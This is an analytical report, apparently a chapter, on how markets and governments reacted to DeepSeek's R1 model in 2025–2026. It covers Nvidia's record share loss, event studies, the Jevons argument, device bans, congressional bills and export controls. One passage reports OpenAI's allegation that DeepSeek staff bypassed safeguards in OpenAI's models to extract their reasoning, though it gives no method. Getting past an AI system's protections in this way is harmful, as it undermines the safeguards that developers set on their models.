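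### What fell and what rose

The table gives changes between the market closes on Friday 24 January and Monday 27 January. The figures come from Taboga, Carew and colleagues, Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025), and Hansen and Alpert's *AI Stock Rout* (2025).

| Company or index | Business | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Data-centre equipment | −29.9 |
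| Vistra | Electricity | −28.3 |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8 |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1 |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4 |
| Nvidia | Chips | −17.0 |
| Oracle | Software and data centres | −13.8 |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chip companies | −9.1 |
| Alphabet | Google's parent | −4.2 |
| Nasdaq 100 | Large, mostly technology companies | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | Software and data centres | −2.1 |
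| S&P 500 | Large American companies | −1.5 |
| Amazon | Retail and data centres | +0.2 |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 30 large American companies | +0.7 |
| Meta | Social media | +1.9 |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3 |

Bloomberg put Nvidia's loss at $589 billion. Carew and colleagues at Reuters put it at $593 billion, using data from the financial data company LSEG, and an earlier version of their report gave $592.7 billion. Both agencies worked from the same $24.20 fall in the share price, to $118.42. Their figures imply about 24.34 billion shares for Bloomberg and 24.49 billion for Reuters, so they seem to have used slightly different share counts. By either figure, the loss was more than twice the previous one-day record for a single company, which Nvidia itself had set in September 2024.

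Nvidia's fall accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in the S&P 500, which weights companies by market value. Nvidia made up 6.8 per cent of the index on the Friday before, according to Sumit (2025), in *Nvidia Almost Single-Handedly Takes Down the S&P 500*. Its 17 per cent fall therefore took about 1.15 percentage points off the index, which fell by 1.46 per cent. The rest of the index fell by about 0.33 per cent on average, and Broadcom's fall accounts for that. A fund holding the same 500 companies in equal amounts ended the day slightly up.

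### An event study of Nvidia, by hand

Some of Nvidia's 17 per cent would have happened in any general fall in the market. Economists use an event study to take that part out. They first look at a period before the event and measure how strongly a share usually moves with the market. This sensitivity is called beta. A share with a beta of 2 tends to move by 2 per cent when the market moves by 1 per cent. The expected return on the day of the event is

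E = α + β × M

where M is the market's return and α is the share's average daily drift, which is close to zero. The abnormal return is the actual return minus E. If the event lasts several days, the abnormal returns for those days are added up to give a cumulative abnormal return.

A proper study would estimate beta from daily prices before January 2025. For illustration, this calculation uses the five-year beta of 1.76 for Nvidia in TradingView's *What Does Beta Mean in Stocks*, though a stock report from the University of Iowa (2026) gives 2.36. The S&P 500 fell by 1.46 per cent on 27 January, so with α set to zero, Nvidia's expected return was 1.76 × −1.46, or −2.6 per cent. Its actual return was −17.0 per cent, which leaves an abnormal return of −14.4 per cent. Nvidia had been worth about $3.49 trillion on the previous Friday, so the abnormal loss was roughly $500 billion.

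Nvidia was itself the main reason the market fell, so that calculation counts part of the company's own bad news as a market movement. If M is instead the return on the rest of the index, Nvidia's abnormal loss is larger.

| Market used | Beta | Expected return (%) | Abnormal return (%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole S&P 500 | 1.76 | −2.6 | −14.4 | $500 billion |
| Whole S&P 500 | 2.36 | −3.4 | −13.5 | $470 billion |
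| S&P 500 without Nvidia | 1.76 | −0.6 | −16.4 | $570 billion |
| S&P 500 without Nvidia | 2.36 | −0.8 | −16.2 | $570 billion |

In every row, at least four-fifths of the fall was specific to Nvidia. An event study cannot identify the cause, because it counts any unusual price movement in the window as an effect of the event, and 27 January had other news. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) mentions Trump's threat of tariffs on Colombia the day before, interest-rate decisions due in the United States and Europe, and Meta and Microsoft results due later in the week. None of these would obviously have cut Nvidia's value by a sixth, but the tariff threat might account for some of the fall.

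### What the studies found

Taboga compared the closing prices of a set of indices and companies on 24 and 27 January, without adjusting for the movement of the market. He warned that the results were not estimates of causal effects, or even upper bounds on them, because companies were reporting their earnings at the time. Semiconductor shares around the world fell by 12 per cent, while world shares as a whole fell by 0.9 per cent. Among Chinese companies with their own AI models, Alibaba rose by 2.9 per cent and Tencent by 1.4 per cent. He concluded from these differences that investors had treated R1 as news about how much computing it takes to produce AI. After Kimi K3 in July 2026, by contrast, shares in rival Chinese laboratories fell the most.

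Zhao, a doctoral student at Singapore Management University, studied whether companies that use AI gained from R1. The sample was 3,474 listed American companies, excluding AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao counted 733 of them as exposed to generative AI because someone had mentioned the technology on their quarterly calls with investors in 2023 or 2024. Zhao then compared each company's returns with those expected from a three-factor model, which accounts for market movements and the usual differences between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. On this measure, the exposed companies did about 1.2 per cent better than the others from 21 to 28 January, after controlling for industry, size, debt, profitability and other characteristics.

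The result held in a shorter window ending on 28 January and did not appear in the six trading days before the release. Companies that had talked only about older kinds of AI did no better than the rest. The gain was larger for small and young companies, which have less money for expensive subscriptions, and for companies with secrets to protect, which could run an open-weight model on their own machines. AI developers and hardware suppliers, which Zhao tested separately, had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6 per cent.

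Zhao multiplied 1.2 per cent by the exposed companies' total value of $16.7 trillion to estimate a gain of about $200 billion. This figure is less reliable than the 1.2 per cent. It assumes that R1 did not change the value of the unexposed companies, and most of the $16.7 trillion belongs to large companies, for which Zhao's own results suggest a smaller effect. Any study of a single date also has the problem that companies that talk about generative AI tend to rise and fall together, so the 733 companies provide much less independent evidence than 733 unrelated ones would. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it is the most careful of the studies.

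Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* is a much weaker study. It covers 152 AI companies listed on mainland Chinese exchanges and estimates their normal returns over 120 trading days, using the CSI 300 index of large companies as the market. Over the ten trading days after the release, their average cumulative abnormal return was 5.9 per cent. The 38 companies that supply computing power gained 15.1 per cent, and the 99 that build applications gained 4.9 per cent. By the twentieth day, the suppliers were up 28.7 per cent and the application companies had lost their gain.

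Li reports very high statistical significance for these results, but the tables show 1,672 observations, which is 152 companies times the eleven days in the window. Counting each company eleven times makes the average look far more certain than it is. The results also depend on the choice of index. When Li replaced the CSI 300 with the CSI 1000, which covers smaller companies, the ten-day gain shrank from 5.9 to 1.1 per cent and the twenty-day result went from a 3.6 per cent gain to a 4.2 per cent loss. Li nevertheless wrote that the direction of the results had not changed. The safest reading is that Chinese suppliers of computing power did well in the weeks after R1. Zhao found a stronger effect among Chinese companies than in the United States, which gives some independent support for a Chinese gain.

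Two smaller papers looked at American technology shares. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant negative reaction among semiconductor companies, which agrees with the prices above. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, examined 11 of the largest companies from ten days before the release to ten days after it. They found negative abnormal returns before, during and after the event and took this as confirmation that R1 had disrupted the market. But the release could not have lowered prices before anyone knew of it, so the earlier negative returns suggest that the model of normal returns was wrong for these companies in that month, or that something else was pushing their shares down.

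### The recovery

Many analysts rejected the case for selling almost at once. Kahn argued on the day of the selloff that DeepSeek might threaten Nvidia less than people assumed. Nvidia pointed out that running models such as R1 takes large numbers of its chips. According to *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025), the investment bank Jefferies called the reaction "largely overdone". Brian Colello of the research firm Morningstar kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share, above Monday's closing price, because customers still wanted more AI chips than they could get. He also doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their plans. Some of the reassurance was poor. A manager at Synovus Trust, which owned almost a million Nvidia shares, wrongly told Reuters that DeepSeek's model, which has 671 billion parameters, was for phones and personal computers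 rather than data centres.

Nvidia's shares fell further before they recovered. They dropped 8.5 per cent in one day at the end of February (Los Angeles Times, *Wall Street falls sharply as Nvidia tumbles 8.5% and AI mania falters*, 2025). In April 2025, when new American tariffs caused a general fall in share prices, they fell as low as $86.62, more than a quarter below the close on 27 January. By the time of the University of Iowa's report in the spring of 2026, Nvidia was worth $4.64 trillion, about a third more than before the DeepSeek fall.

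The fear concerned demand for chips, so sales were the better test of it. Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the fall, or about $33 billion a quarter. It was $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. Customers had probably placed many of the orders behind the April 2025 figure before they heard of R1, but by the 2026 quarter they had had more than a year to cut their orders.

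### The Jevons argument

The optimists' main argument goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after engineers had made steam engines more efficient. Steam power became cheaper, and people found so many new uses for it that the extra coal burned outweighed the savings from efficiency. Ed Mills of the financial firm Raymond James applied the same reasoning to AI the day after the fall. If each task needs less computing, more businesses can afford AI, and total demand for chips may rise.

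Whether total computing rises depends on how strongly users respond to price. Suppose that the price of a token is proportional to the computing it needs, e, and that demand for tokens is proportional to e^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand. Total computing is the number of tokens times e, so it is proportional to e^(1−ε). If e falls tenfold and ε is 1.5, people use about 32 times as many tokens and total computing roughly triples. If ε is 0.5, they use only about three times as many and total computing falls by about two-thirds. Investors who sold on 27 January were in effect betting on a low elasticity, and those who bought on a high one.

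Taboga thinks events have supported the buyers. He uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers send requests to many companies' models. Its traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64 to 23 per cent over the period, but their traffic grew almost fortyfold.

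These figures refute the prediction that demand for computing would shrink. They are weaker evidence for Jevons's mechanism, in which the fall in price causes the rise in use. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and some of its growth must come from customers who previously bought elsewhere. Taboga notes that reasoning models and agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also use far more tokens per task, so demand might have risen sharply even if prices had not fallen. Nobody can observe how many chips Nvidia would have sold without R1's release.

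The recovery does not prove that selling was foolish. Investors had some reason to become slightly less certain of enormous spending on chips. Nvidia's shares were trading at 56 times earnings, so most of their value lay in profits many years away. In the simplest textbook formula, the price-to-earnings ratio equals 1 / (r − g), where r is the return investors require and g is the expected growth rate of earnings for ever. A ratio of 56 means that r − g is about 1.8 per cent, so lowering g by about a third of a percentage point cuts the price by 17 per cent. The formula is far too simple for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, but it shows how a modest doubt about distant demand can produce a record loss.

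### What investors inferred about China

Commentators that day discussed both Chinese competition and demand for chips. Kathleen Brooks of the trading platform XTB told AFP that China was challenging American dominance in technology and might win the AI race. Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management told Reuters that R1 could reduce the need for chips, new power stations and large data centres. If investors had mainly feared that American companies would lose to Chinese ones, they should have sold the companies that build or depend on American AI models. If they had mainly doubted the demand for computing, they should have sold its suppliers and kept the companies that pay for it.

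Prices followed the second pattern closely. Shares fell in companies that supply computing or something it needs, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Vertiv and the power companies. Meta and Amazon, which buy large amounts of computing and develop their own AI models, ended the day slightly higher. Oracle had just signed up to build data centres for Stargate, and it fell by 13.8 per cent. A French or American startup with the same model and claimed cost would probably have set off much the same selling.

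Some share price movements also fit the first reading. Alphabet, which develops some of the leading American models, fell by 4.2 per cent, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, fell by 2.1 per cent. R1 threatened OpenAI and Anthropic most directly, but neither had listed shares. The modest gains at Alibaba and Tencent may reflect greater confidence in Chinese AI, or the hope of cheaper models for their own services.

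Prices on 27 January also show that investors had little fear of conflict between the United States and China. Investors bought government bonds, yen and Swiss francs, as they usually do when shares fall sharply. But the Dow rose, Hong Kong's main index gained 0.7 per cent and oil fell more than 2 per cent. Analysts expected Washington to respond with money. Raymond James thought Congress might pass an AI version of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories, and the investment bank Evercore ISI expected more government funding for military uses of AI.

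## How governments read the release in the first months

On the evening of 27 January, a few hours after the record fall in Nvidia's shares, President Trump told House Republicans at his resort outside Miami that R1 was "a wake-up call for our industries", which needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also welcomed the idea of a faster and cheaper way to build AI, because American companies could also use it to get the same result for less money. According to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*, he said this would be good only if DeepSeek's claims were true, and added that "nobody really knows if it is".

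House Speaker Mike Johnson took a harsher line on China at the same event, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 proved Trump right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. The Washington Times (2025) also quoted him as saying "I'm confident in the U.S., but we can't be complacent". Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that DeepSeek had apparently blindsided the administration as well as investors.

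The next day Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications (Axios, *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*, 2025). She did not say what the review would involve or whether any action would follow, Reuters reported. Sacks said the same day that intellectual property theft might have played a part (Reuters, *White House evaluates effect of China AI app DeepSeek on national security*, 2025).

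Trump doubted the rival's claims in public and ordered a review, as the "wait and see" view of uncertainty predicts. But he had other reasons to sound calm. Share prices had just fallen sharply, and less than a week earlier he had appeared with the companies behind Stargate, whose $500 billion plan looked less sensible if AI was about to become cheap.

### The Sputnik comparison

Two days before he compared R1 to Sputnik, Marc Andreessen praised the model as "a profound gift to the world", in a post that TechSpot reproduced. He seems to have meant the comparison as encouragement for Americans to compete rather than a call to arms, and Trump used "wake-up call" in the same way.

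Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at CSIS, argued that R1 was not a Sputnik moment. The Soviet Union built its satellite in near-total secrecy and largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek relied on American chips and on research that both countries publish. Sputnik was also a single first, while AI developers overtake each other repeatedly, and a company that publishes its weights lets its rivals build on them. Atalan advised the administration to take a long view "rather than defaulting to retaliatory measures". He recommended support for open models, more AI infrastructure, and narrower but better-enforced export controls. Without these, he warned, the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment.

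Atalan's argument about the technology is strong, because R1 followed an American product and so did not show that China could do something the United States could not. His suggestion that the Chinese government had probably coordinated R1 with three other Chinese releases is much weaker. He offered only their timing as evidence, and companies have ordinary reasons to publish their work before the Lunar New Year holiday.

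Sixteen months later, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, put Sputnik and DeepSeek in the same category because both defied the surprised side's expectations. Americans had known that a satellite was possible but had not expected a seemingly backward Soviet Union to launch one first. They argued that DeepSeek was likewise a "strategic shock" to American policymakers because it overturned the assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Atalan could accept this and still be right about the technology, because a country can be badly surprised by an advance it helped its rival make.

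Langan Riekhof and Lin probably overstate how firmly Washington held that assumption, since official estimates of the American lead had already come down before R1. Their definition also requires a strategic surprise to call for a major response, and they admit that this makes the label partly a choice by policymakers. If so, calling DeepSeek a strategic shock does not explain how governments reacted, because the label depends partly on their reaction.

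Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also thought that DeepSeek had caught many policymakers completely off guard, even though others had publicly pointed out the company's importance beforehand. This suggests that inattention was a bigger problem for the government than a lack of information.

### How large was the American lead?

Axios wrote on 28 January that DeepSeek had shaken a consensus that the United States was well ahead. Later estimates of the lead differed. In April a House committee quoted an unnamed American AI executive who said that industry talk of an 18-month lead "obfuscates reality" and that the lead was closer to three months. In May Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told an audience of AI researchers and policymakers that recent Chinese advances had "erased our lead". But his evidence, in *DoD & AGI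 Preparedness* (Beall 2025), was that DeepSeek's models matched what American models could do "merely months ago", which implies a short lead.

In July the Trump administration wrote that the United States was the global leader in data-centre construction, chip performance and AI models, but did not say how large its lead was. Yusuf Mahmood later told the same House committee in written testimony that the usual estimate of that lead was about seven months. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate at the time of the release, and near the low end of what officials had said before it.

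The speakers also had reasons to prefer certain figures, since a small lead supports an executive's request for government help and a large one supports an administration's defense of its policies. None of them explained how they had measured the lead. The best-founded estimates changed little, so R1 drew politicians' attention to the gap more than it changed the gap's size.

### Keeping DeepSeek off government devices

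The first official measures concerned the DeepSeek app and website, which send what users type to the company's servers in China. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. Someone who downloads R1's weights and runs them on an American computer sends DeepSeek nothing. Blocking the app therefore protects data but does not stop the model from spreading.

- **24 January.** An email told some US Navy personnel not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity". The press called this a ban, but the Navy said that reporters had misread correspondence about its general policy on generative AI, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). A Navy official said that the email had gone to fewer than 40 people before it circulated more widely, as TechSpot noted.
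- **28 January.** The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block DeepSeek's website. Staff had been connecting their work computers to it for at least two days, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025). Officials were still trying to find out how many had done so through a web browser, The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) added.
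- **Late January.** House of Representatives officials warned staff that people were already using DeepSeek to spread malicious software, and restricted it on all House-issued devices, according to Babel's *The Pentagon and the US Congress prohibit their personnel from using DeepSeek*.
- **31 January.** Texas became the first state to ban DeepSeek from government devices. New York and Virginia followed in February.
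- **March.** Bureaus of the Commerce Department told their staff not to use DeepSeek on government equipment.

In February Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the Pentagon's chief information officer to report by 4 March how many employees had connected to Chinese servers, whether the DeepSeek app was gone from every device, and whether China could have obtained sensitive information (Budd, 2025). Firstpost reported that some of the armed services were also considering rules on Chinese-made models in general. These questions and remedies concern information security, and the Pentagon handled DeepSeek much as it would any other foreign app that collected too much data.

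Other governments acted on similar grounds. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service on 30 January after finding DeepSeek's answers about its use of personal data inadequate. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry told government departments not to use it, and on 4 February Australia ordered its removal from all federal government devices. South Korean ministries blocked it in early February. The country's privacy regulator then had new downloads suspended until late April, by which time DeepSeek had changed its handling of user data. The Czech government banned it from public administration in July, after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency.

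Italy and South Korea were enforcing privacy law, which applies to companies from any country, while Taiwan, Australia and the Czech Republic were protecting state information against China in particular. None of the five tried to stop people from running the published weights. In its public monitor of AI incidents, the OECD classed the affair as a hazard rather than an incident because the press had reported plausible risks but no actual harm (OECD's *Global Ban on AI Chatbot DeepSeek Over Security and Privacy Fears* (2025)).

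### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed going much further than the agencies had. On 29 January Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have banned trade in AI technology with China, joint research with China, and American investment in Chinese AI companies. Critics pointed out that the import ban might make downloading R1 a crime.

In February Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House. They modeled it on the 2022 law that removed the Chinese-owned app TikTok from federal devices. In June members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of federal agencies unless an exemption applied.

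None of these bills had become law by the end of July. In December 2025, Congress used its annual defence act to order the Pentagon to remove models made by DeepSeek and High-Flyer from its systems. Legislators from both parties could agree on what the government itself should use, but they gave much less support to Hawley's wider ban, which would have affected American researchers and companies already building on Chinese open-weight models.

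### The Select Committee's report

The bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) began collecting information on DeepSeek in January, and on the 29th its leaders wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, about Nvidia's H20 chip. They told him that DeepSeek's model "made extensive use" of the H20 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). DeepSeek had reported using the H800, and nobody had published evidence that it had used any other chip for training.

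The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published a longer report on 16 April, a day after Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In the summary, the committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The evidence for the report's four accusations varies a great deal.

The first claim in the House Select Committee on the CCP's report was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it stored user data in China, and security researchers had found code linking its login page to China Mobile. But the committee conceded later in the report that the extent of the data transmission was "unconfirmed".

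The committee's evidence of censorship is good. It cited a test in which DeepSeek's chatbot suppressed or altered its answers to 85 per cent of questions about subjects sensitive to the CCP. Chinese rules require AI services to reflect "core socialist values". Users had noticed immediately that the chatbot would not discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. CAISI's tests that autumn also supported the committee's finding.

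The committee reported new claims about distillation. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had bypassed protections in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international bank accounts. If this is right, DeepSeek's later denial to Nature's referees was misleading or false. Outsiders cannot judge the evidence because the committee kept OpenAI's document on file without publishing it. The committee called the practice unlawful in its summary, but in the body of the report it showed only that distillation would break OpenAI's terms of use.

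The fourth accusation, based on a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had 60,000 Nvidia chips, was that the company reportedly used "tens of thousands" that were restricted from export to China. The breakdown of that estimate is less damning than the committee's wording suggests.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal position when DeepSeek or High-Flyer could have bought it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Bought in 2021, before the controls |
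| H800 | 10,000 | Legal to sell to China until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal to sell to China until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not legal to sell to China without a licence |

Only the disputed H100s could be evidence of smuggling. The committee also said that three people charged in Singapore had illegally exported Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but its source was a news story about fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The American government was still investigating the Singapore route at the time.

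A week later, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in its newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that the report had revealed illegal diversion of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek through shell companies. The report's wording was more cautious, with terms such as "appears" and "reportedly". Politicians were turning uncertain estimates into facts, which worries people who expect leaders to assume the worst, but they used those facts to argue for trade restrictions. The committee asked for controls on more chips, including the H20, and on remote access to data centres. It also wanted more money for BIS, rewards for people who report smuggling, technology to locate exported chips, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. It also opened an investigation of Nvidia, according to Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*.

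### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended measures for federal agencies. Its chapters of recommendations never mention DeepSeek (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI policy documents), but several of the measures address problems that R1 had exposed.

The administration told CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and CCP talking points, and to assess the capability, security flaws and adoption of both American and foreign systems. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) saw the first instruction as "clearly focused" on the growing popularity of Chinese models. The administration also told intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. Anderson-Samways linked this instruction directly to the surprise over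 DeepSeek.

The administration also began to support American open-weight models, arguing that they could become global standards in business and research and so had "geostrategic value". R1 had shown how a Chinese company could gain users around the world by giving its model away. A ban on DeepSeek in federal offices could not prevent that, but a good American alternative might.

In the introduction to its AI plan, the Trump administration described a race for "global dominance" that the country had to win as it had won the space race, according to *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated extract published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The Sputnik comparison had entered official policy without mention of DeepSeek. Trump had wanted many of the measures, such as faster permits for data centres and power plants, before R1, so the plan is poor evidence of how much the release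 changed.

### Beijing's treatment of DeepSeek

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before American investors did. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang heard from experts and business people. On 17 February he joined the country's best-known entrepreneurs at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. Over the following weeks, local governments, state-owned companies and hospitals announced that they were adopting DeepSeek's models, and state media celebrated the company.

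Official favour also brought control over DeepSeek's staff. American news outlets reported in March that some employees could not travel abroad freely because the company or its parent was holding their passports. They also reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States. The reported aim was to prevent leaks of valuable knowledge, and perhaps also to keep executives from being detained abroad. Beijing seems to have treated DeepSeek's staff as a national asset, even though the company gave its models away.

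The Select Committee argued that DeepSeek had been close to the state all along. It pointed out that the company worked in a state-subsidised technology district in Hangzhou, that Liang had studied under a professor whose research included drone swarms, and that the company had links to a state-backed laboratory and state-linked hardware distributors. Such links are common among Chinese technology companies and do not show that the state directed DeepSeek's work. A state that wanted to control a breakthrough in secret would probably not have let the company publish the weights and the method.

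For American officials, the honours Liang received after R1 made it harder to see DeepSeek as an ordinary private company. The Select Committee claimed in April that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to write code and to develop models with possible uses in cyber warfare. In June an unnamed senior State Department official told the press that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official was alleging more than military use, which alone would not prove that the company had cooperated, since anyone, including an army, can download an open-weight model.

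### Signs of a military response

The Pentagon's known actions towards DeepSeek in these months were small and defensive. It blocked a website and considered rules for its own staff. None of the official statements and documents described above contains a threat of force against China's AI industry, a change in the alert level of American forces, or a budget request justified by DeepSeek's progress.

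The Select Committee came closest to military language. It warned that a weaponised AI in an adversary's hands might prove "a decisive advantage before a conflict starts". It therefore recommended that national security agencies identify the researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks most critical to China's progress. Such a list could help officials enforce export controls or help someone choose targets for sabotage, though the committee mentioned only monitoring. Its members, who as legislators do not command forces, also proposed contingency plans for the challenges that competition over advanced AI might bring, and war games that took AI into account, with the stated aim of deterring conflict.

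The military measures in the administration's July plan concerned the use and protection of American AI. The plan recommended that the Pentagon adopt AI faster, build a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and secure priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It also called for data centres for military and intelligence work that could resist attacks by the most capable states. An administration that feared sabotage of its facilities might take such precautions.

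Beall was more worried about war. In a speech in May, he warned that governments would be increasingly tempted to attack first once they believed that advanced AI could give a rival a permanent advantage. He said there were already "whispers in war colleges and military journals" about bombing data centres. He called such talk irresponsible, and wanted the United States to prepare for raids, missile strikes and assassination attempts against its own AI industry while it sought a treaty with China. Beall had left the government and named no plan or planner, so his speech is evidence that some specialists were discussing preventive war, but only weak evidence that the government was considering it.

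On 27 January, DeepSeek announced that "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services were disrupting new registrations. It did not name a culprit, and registered users could still log in. The attacks could in principle have been a covert state operation, but an app that had become popular so suddenly would attract criminals and pranksters anyway. They also made little sense as sabotage, because by then anyone could have copied R1's weights.

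## The export-control argument, January 2025 to June 2026

Within ten days of R1's release, people who wanted looser chip controls and people who wanted tighter ones were both citing it as evidence. They mostly agreed on the facts. DeepSeek said it had used Nvidia's H800s, which complied with the first American limits, and R1 performed nearly as well as o1. They disagreed over what Chinese companies would have built without the controls, which nobody could observe. Several of the people arguing also had a financial stake in the answer.

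### Whether R1 proved that the controls had failed

The simplest argument runs as follows:

- The United States restricted chip sales to stop China from building models close to the best American ones.
- A Chinese company has built such a model.
- Therefore the restrictions failed.

The conclusion follows only if the opening premise states the aim of the controls correctly, and officials had described that aim in several ways. In 2022 BIS cited weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS until January 2025, spoke of impeding China's work on large language models. A Chinese model four months behind o1 is consistent with impeding that work if the same company would have been level or ahead with unlimited chips. R1 does refute the stronger claim that a Chinese company could not get near the frontier without the best chips.

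It also matters how DeepSeek got its chips, because a control can fail either when buyers evade it or when sellers can legally supply something nearly as good. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant", a statement Dario Amodei quoted in his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, because proof that DeepSeek had used smuggled H100s would have strengthened the case for stricter rules on Nvidia's products. If Nvidia was right, BIS had drawn its 2022 limit badly. BIS had reached that conclusion itself by October 2023, and it replaced the limit more than a year before R1 came out.

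Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, replied that Washington had never designed the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He wrote that a billion dollars of trade can be hidden, but a hundred billion is hard to hide, and a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. He was probably right about smuggling, but his account of the controls' purpose is less convincing. BIS required a licence for every chip above the performance limit and said it would refuse most applications, so it meant to keep out small shipments too.

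### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, appeared on 29 January and went further. On this view the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow:

- Engineers who have too few chips look for ways to do more with each one.
- The controls left DeepSeek's engineers short of chips, and they found large savings.
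- Other Chinese developers can use the same savings, and will still have them if chips become plentiful.
- Therefore the controls accelerated Chinese AI.

Brookings added that broad controls cost American companies foreign sales. Brookings has no chips to sell, but Nvidia made the same complaint and did.

There is good evidence for the middle premise. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to work around the H800's slow link, which they would not have needed on the H100. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation, reproduces an interview that founder Liang Wenfeng gave in July 2024, six months before R1. Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones, with weaker model design and training doubling the requirement and less efficient use of data doubling it again. He said DeepSeek therefore had to study new designs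 to get stronger models from limited resources.

But Liang described the controls only as an obstacle. His company had enough money, he said, and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". V3's memory compression began with one young researcher who wanted to design an alternative to the usual method. American companies with far more chips also look for such savings. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and very occasionally 10 times. He denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness.

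The argument also depends on how severe the shortage is, because a company ends up ahead only if the shortage leads its engineers to extra efficiency gains that more than make up for the lost computing power. DeepSeek's loss was small. The H800 did the arithmetic of AI training about as fast as an H100 and was weaker mainly in its link to other chips, and clever software could make up for much of that weakness. If BIS had held DeepSeek to a tenth of the chips it wanted, its engineers would have needed an extra tenfold gain in efficiency just to break even. DeepSeek's experience therefore supports the argument about mild controls but is little evidence about severe ones.

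Chinese companies did not act as though scarcity was helping them. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more of Nvidia's H20 chips in early 2025 to meet demand for DeepSeek's models, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

### Whether the controls were too new to judge

Defenders of the controls had a different answer, based on the age of DeepSeek's hardware:

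- Companies keep using chips for years after they buy them.
- DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.
- Therefore R1 reflects the loose rules of 2022, and cannot show whether the stricter ones work.

Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at CSIS, told a House committee that, according to former officials, the government understood the problem with the A800 and H800 internally by December 2022, yet BIS took until October 2023 to stop their sale. Allen had no precise figure for how many Nvidia sold in the meantime, but called it "an enormous number". Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to the end of October 2023, though that includes chips for other purposes, such as games. Allen also pointed out that DeepSeek could not say it had used H100s without admitting it had broken American law, which is a reason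 to treat its account of its chips with some caution.

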